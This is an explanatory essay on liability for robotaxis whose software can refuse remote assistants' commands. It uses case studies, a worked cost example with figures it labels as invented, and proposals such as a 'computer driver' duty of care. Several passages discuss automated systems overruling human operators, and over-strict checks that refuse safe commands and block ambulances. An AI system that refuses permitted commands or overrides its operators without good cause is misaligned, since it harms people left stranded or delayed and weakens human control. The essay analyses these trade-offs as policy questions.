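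In Britain, the insurer could dispute that there had been an "accident", since the car had hit nobody. The man would probably have to rely on negligence. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable for an unjustified delay in reaching a woman with asthma. The service had accepted her emergency call, whereas the robotaxi company had made no promise to the man. A court might still hold that a company owes a duty to people who need the emergency services when its cars block the street.

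American traffic laws require vehicles to make way for an ambulance with its lights and siren on. If the car could have reversed safely, the company would struggle to defend leaving it there. The dispute would be about the six minutes after the refusal, and how quickly the staff noticed the ambulance, contacted its crew and found another way to clear the street.

San Francisco had a real dispute of this kind in August 2023. The fire department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who had been hit by a human-driven car. The patient later died. Cruise said that one of its cars had left promptly and that other traffic had been able to pass. They disagreed about basic facts that cameras could record, but showing how any delay had affected the patient would still have required medical evidence.

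#### Was the refusal itself a mistake?

In this version, the assistant has done little to cause the delay, since the car rejected the approval. If the assistant saw the ambulance and did nothing for five minutes, that would be a separate act of negligence. In Germany, the supervisor must also begin any measures needed for traffic safety once the car has entered the minimal risk condition.

The manufacturer can defend the refusal because the girl was in danger. The car's position while it waited is harder to defend. If the car had stopped straight behind the van without first turning towards the gap, the cycle lane would have stayed open and the ambulance might have got through. The man's lawyers should therefore attack the design of the stop rather than the decision to protect the child. In Texas, they could offer the straight stop as the safer alternative design, which would have cost the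 manufacturer almost nothing.

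## Whether liability gives companies good reason to build refusal in

A company that has to pay when its vehicles hurt people has a financial reason to make them safer. In the lecture *Autonomous Vehicles*, Bergmann (2026) lists three aims of liability: compensating victims, charging the cost of a risk to whoever controls, causes or benefits from it, and encouraging safe design. Whether liability encourages companies to build vehicles that refuse dangerous commands depends on how much of the harm the companies pay for and how much the refusals cost.

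### The argument and its weak points

The argument for refusal has four steps:

1. The company will have to pay for harm it could have foreseen.
2. A dangerous command from a person is foreseeable.
3. The vehicle can check commands at a reasonable cost.
4. A vehicle that obeys without checking is therefore defective, and the company saves money by adding the check.

The argument is weakest on whether the company will pay. The Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus without hurting anyone, so nobody could claim damages for an injury. Koopman also sees no sign that state regulators penalised Waymo for dozens of such violations. He suggests penalty points for automated vehicles, which could force a company to suspend its service or avoid the situation its cars cannot handle.

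Even an injured person may find a claim isn't worth bringing. In Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, the attorney Susanna Gallun points out that nobody can question driving software on a witness stand, and Koopman calls product liability too expensive for individual victims. If a claim were worth $80,000 and experts charged $200,000 to examine the software (both figures are invented), few lawyers would take the case.

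The company that pays may also be different from the one that designs the vehicle. In Germany, the keeper's insurer pays first and often fails to recover the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has a reason to improve the check only if operators demand it, for example because insurers charge lower premiums for vehicles that have one.

The second step is much stronger. In January 2024, two years before the mistake in Austin, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider lost control and fell, apparently while reacting to the car, but there were no reports of injuries. Companies also train, test and audit their remote staff because they expect mistakes.

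Whether a check is feasible depends on the command. Waymo says it confirms in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths as designed, so a company would struggle to argue that this check is impractical. The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe no comparable test for false answers, which are harder to detect.

A vehicle without a check is not necessarily defective just because the check was feasible. Bergmann suggests asking whether an identifiable change to the system would have prevented the accident, and whether people at the company had expressed concern in memos. But a change that prevents one accident can cause others, so a court may also have to consider the safe commands the vehicle would have refused with the change.

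### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet receives 10,000 commands a year, of which 10 are dangerous. Each dangerous command has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5 million injury if the vehicle obeys it. The expected cost is

10 × 0.02 × $5 million = $1 million a year.

A check stops nine of the ten, which leaves $100,000. It also wrongly refuses 200 safe commands. Each wrong refusal costs $300 in staff time and lost fares, which adds $60,000. Each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a delay that does $2 million of harm, such as by blocking an ambulance, which adds $40,000 on average.

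| Expected yearly cost | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries from obeyed commands | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Staff time and lost fares | – | $60,000 |
| Harm from delays | – | $40,000 |
| **Total for everyone** | **$1,000,000** | **$200,000** |
| **Company's cost if it pays for 10% of the injuries and all costs of refusing** | **$100,000** | **$110,000** |

A company that paid for all the injuries would save $800,000 by installing the check. If it paid for only 10 per cent of them, the check would cost $10,000 more than it saved, so the company would leave it out. Victims, their families and their health insurers would bear the other $900,000.

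In this example, the check saves the company money if the company bears more than about 11 per cent of the harm from obeyed commands. That threshold rises with the cost of developing and maintaining the check. If that cost is $350,000 a year, the company would have to bear more than half the harm for the check to save it money, although everyone together would still gain $450,000.

Nobody has published what share of victims' losses robotaxi companies pay. In Yoshida's *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Koopman argues that product liability claims are much more expensive and harder to win than negligence claims, so some victims may get nothing. A small company may also have too little money or insurance to pay. Large settlements such as Cruise's are evidence that companies do pay, but they provide little information about the people who never brought a claim.

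The assumption that the company bears every cost of refusing is also doubtful. The company loses the fares, but a patient in a delayed ambulance may be unable to prove that the delay caused his injury. If the company also paid for only 10 per cent of the harm from delays, the check would cost it $74,000 in total, and the company would install the check.

Better sensors could change the decision even if the law stayed the same. If they halved the number of wrong refusals, the company in the table would pay $60,000 with the check and $100,000 without it.

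### Liability for delays

A company that pays for injuries but not for delays may build a vehicle that stops too often. Suppose a stricter check in the same example catches all ten dangerous commands but refuses 500 safe ones. The total cost is $250,000, or $50,000 more than with the ordinary check. A company that pays for every injury but for none of the harm from delays would spend $150,000 with the stricter check and $160,000 with the ordinary one. It would therefore choose the stricter check, and people stuck behind its vehicles would bear the extra delays.

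Companies also have reasons not to make their vehicles stop too readily. Passengers stop using a service that often strands them, and regulators can act even when nobody sues, as Texas did after robotaxis blocked first responders. A company that faces claims for harmful delays also has a reason to make its vehicles wait where they obstruct less. Liability therefore has to cover harm from badly designed stops as well as from badly chosen movements.

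Liability could also keep useful vehicles off the road. *Self driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015) warned that manufacturers might hesitate to sell fully self-driving cars because victims would be more likely to sue them. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week in the United States, so liability had not stopped the leading company. It may still have discouraged smaller companies, though that would be harder to notice.

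### What the companies' assurances commit them to

Most of the companies that answered Markey said their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A company might say less for fear that such a statement creates a duty to make it true. The law does not usually treat a public assurance as a promise to every pedestrian, but a lawyer could use the statement as evidence that the company knew about the danger and considered a check feasible.

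Product names can have a similar effect. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argues that the Benavides verdict against Tesla depended partly on confusion over the name "Full Self-Driving", although the driver in that case was using Autopilot. Saying nothing about dangerous commands would not protect a company much, since they are foreseeable either way. A narrow, accurate statement would be safer for the company than a broad one and more useful to the public.

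In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman summarises the industry's position that if the remote operator has no steering wheel, the computer is driving and is responsible for safety. Koopman thinks these assurances serve a different purpose, because a victim then cannot easily blame a careless person and has to prove that the product was defective.

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman tests this position with an imaginary shuttle that follows a guide wire, so its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. The company moves the driver to a control room and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Later it adds software that operates the shuttle and requests input from the driver only when it can't determine whether a light is red or green. If the driver presses "go" at a red light, the shuttle enters the junction. The company then renames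 the driver an "assistant" and, without changing anything in the shuttle, claims that the software alone is responsible.

The argument is convincing for a vehicle that almost always does what the assistant says. It is weaker for a vehicle that checks commands against independent information and sometimes refuses them, because the assistant's mistake does not then determine the outcome. Even then, an assistant who carelessly gives a dangerous answer has contributed to any resulting accident. Koopman would therefore impose a duty of care on remote staff whose advice is likely to affect safety by changing how the vehicle behaves.

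In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman replaces the division between drivers and assistants with six roles, each with its own part in safety: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. These roles fit the work better than the single label "assistant", because checking whether a cabin is clean has little in common with deciding whether a light is red.

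State laws differ on who counts as the driver. In Yoshida's interview, Gallun says that Alabama treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator under traffic and criminal law. A victim can then make an ordinary negligence claim, and the employer may have to pay. In Texas, by contrast, she says driver-based liability disappears because the law names the automated driving system as the operator. She probably overstates this, because the Texas definition applies only to traffic law.

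### When the operator takes the blame

A duty of care on remote staff could make it easier for victims to claim, but it could also make the staff convenient people to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can end up being blamed for its failure. Elish compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

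One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Early news reports nevertheless blamed human error.

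Elish finds a similar pattern in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could possibly face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The safety driver was also looking away from the road, so there was some reason to blame her, but blaming only her left out Uber's role.

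A robotaxi company can usually retrain or dismiss an assistant more quickly than it can redesign its software. Tesla takes staff off duty for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility recreates mishandled sessions in simulation and counsels the employee, but dismisses staff if the problem persists or is severe enough. Aurora says it investigates why a person made an error and may change its tools or processes. Aurora's approach is more likely to prevent the next mistake if the first was caused by the assistant's screen or the question the assistant was asked.

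The employer would normally pay the damages for an assistant's negligence, so a duty of care need not ruin the assistant financially. The assistant could still lose the job or face criminal charges. Yoshida compares an honest mistake to a child breaking a neighbour's window with a ball. Somebody has to pay for the window, but nobody goes to jail. That is a sensible model for an assistant who misreads one image, provided the investigation also examines the software that accepted the answer.

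Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed rather than the operator. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Technicians who entered certain commands quickly could trigger an error, and the display then wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. Victims sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the error to the software.

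### Who should have the last word

Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Motional, May Mobility and Aurora all say that the vehicle makes the final decision when a remote assistant gives advice. Aurora led work on an industry guide that takes the same position, and the German Parliament wrote the vehicle's duty to refuse into law. One reason is that the vehicle can check the road just before it moves, without the delay of a video link. Aurora also cites security. Its trucks accept no steering, braking or accelerator commands from outside, so neither its staff nor an intruder can drive them remotely.

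Others want people to keep more authority. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort. In 2023 the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, backed a California bill that would have required a safety operator on board heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed it. The union also wanted to protect its members' jobs, though that does not make its safety argument wrong. Koopman likewise thinks the Cruise car should have needed staff approval before moving again.

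Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to overrule flight computers. Airbus gives the computers priority in normal operation, while Boeing has generally let pilots overrule them by using more force on the controls. But Boeing departed from that principle on the 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the noses of two aircraft down against the pilots' efforts. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing then changed the software to compare two sensors and limited its force so that pilots could always counteract it.

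Three Mile Island shows the danger of the opposite arrangement, because the operators overruled a safety system that was working. People are also bad at taking over from a machine after watching it for hours. Elish cites research showing that pilots pay less attention and lose skills as automation increases, which may help explain why the crew of Air France Flight 447 lost control of their aircraft in 2009.

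The two sides disagree less about stopping the vehicle than about moving it, since most designs let some person stop it. A vehicle that detects a pedestrian in its path should be able to refuse an order to drive on. The case for letting it move when a person has told it to stay is weaker. Waymo says in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not staff have confirmed one. It does not explain how the car makes sure that nobody is trapped underneath, although an automatic pull-over went badly wrong in the Cruise crash.

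Whether staff can override the vehicle's software also affects who pays. The manufacturer will find it harder to blame staff if they can never override the software, but if they can, it gains a possible defence each time they do. That could tempt the manufacturer to offer an override that it doesn't expect anyone to use safely.

### A human driver's duty of care

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose a legal category called the "computer driver" to make manufacturers pay for bad driving without requiring victims to find the faulty code. If an automated driving system drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the victim could bring a negligence claim against its manufacturer. The usual rules on the victim's own carelessness would still apply. Federal authorities would continue to regulate vehicle equipment, and the states driving.

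A driver who runs a red light cannot excuse it by saying that a passenger called the light green. By the same test, a computer driver that ran a red light because a remote operator told it the light was green would be negligent if a careful driver would have seen that it was red.

Koopman's summary of his work with Widen, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), keeps product liability in its more usual role instead of making it the only remedy for everyday crashes. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman distinguish four modes of operation: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. They set rules for when responsibility passes from the machine to a human driver, and they limit findings of contributory negligence, so that manufacturers cannot use a complicated handover as a general defence against claims. A robotaxi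 that asks an assistant a question would presumably remain in autonomous mode, with the manufacturer still responsible for its driving.

Cruise accepted part of this idea. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen says the company held that its vehicles owe other road users a duty of care. He argues that if a human driver would have been liable for worsening the San Francisco woman's injuries by dragging her, Cruise should be liable too.

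The standard of a careful human driver is less clear than it sounds. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes a 1984 report by the New South Wales Law Reform Commission, which found that the fault requirement had lost much of its original meaning in motor accident cases. If courts already find drivers negligent for slips that ordinary people often make, applying the same standard to software could bring manufacturers close to strict liability. That would benefit victims, but it would depart further from ordinary fault than the proposal suggests.

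The human standard can also be too low. A car with lidar may detect a child no driver could have seen, and it should then refuse to move even if a careful human would have gone. Koopman and Widen treat avoiding negligent driving as only one of several requirements for an acceptably safe vehicle. Others include lowering overall risk, not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and complying with industry safety standards.

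Strict liability would avoid the comparison. *Driven to Safety* (2017), from the American Association for Justice, favours it for driverless vehicles. In the worked example, strict liability would probably make the company bear a larger share of the harm, because more victims could claim successfully. The duty-of-care proposal could also do this, but courts would still have to decide what a careful driver would have done.

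### Has liability changed a design?

The American Association for Justice calls litigation "the most consistent and powerful force in strengthening safety standards". Its members are trial lawyers who bring such cases, so the claim needs independent support.

The Ford Pinto case offers some evidence that liability can push a company to make its cars safer. The Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In February 1978 a California jury awarded a badly burned teenager about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million. In June Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars to fit a better filler pipe and a shield for the tank. But the federal regulator had made an initial finding of a defect in May, so it is impossible to say how much the verdict contributed to the recall.

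The appeal court upheld the punitive damages, partly because Ford had weighed human lives against its profits. A company that compared $110,000 with $100,000 and then left out the check would risk creating similar evidence against itself. The prospect of punitive damages could therefore persuade a company to include the check when ordinary compensation would not.

The effect of the lawsuits over the Therac-25 is similarly hard to isolate. The manufacturer later added hardware protection that worked independently of the software, but the US Food and Drug Administration had required the company to correct the machine. Boeing likewise had to change the 737 MAX before regulators would let it fly again.

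There is even less evidence about driverless vehicles that refuse commands. None of the companies told Markey that a claim for damages had led it to build in a refusal. Liability may still have influenced them, because when a company fixes a danger before anyone gets hurt, there is no court case to show it. The changes whose causes are more clearly documented, such as Waymo's school bus recall and the new direction checks on the Yokohama trains, followed incidents that public authorities investigated.
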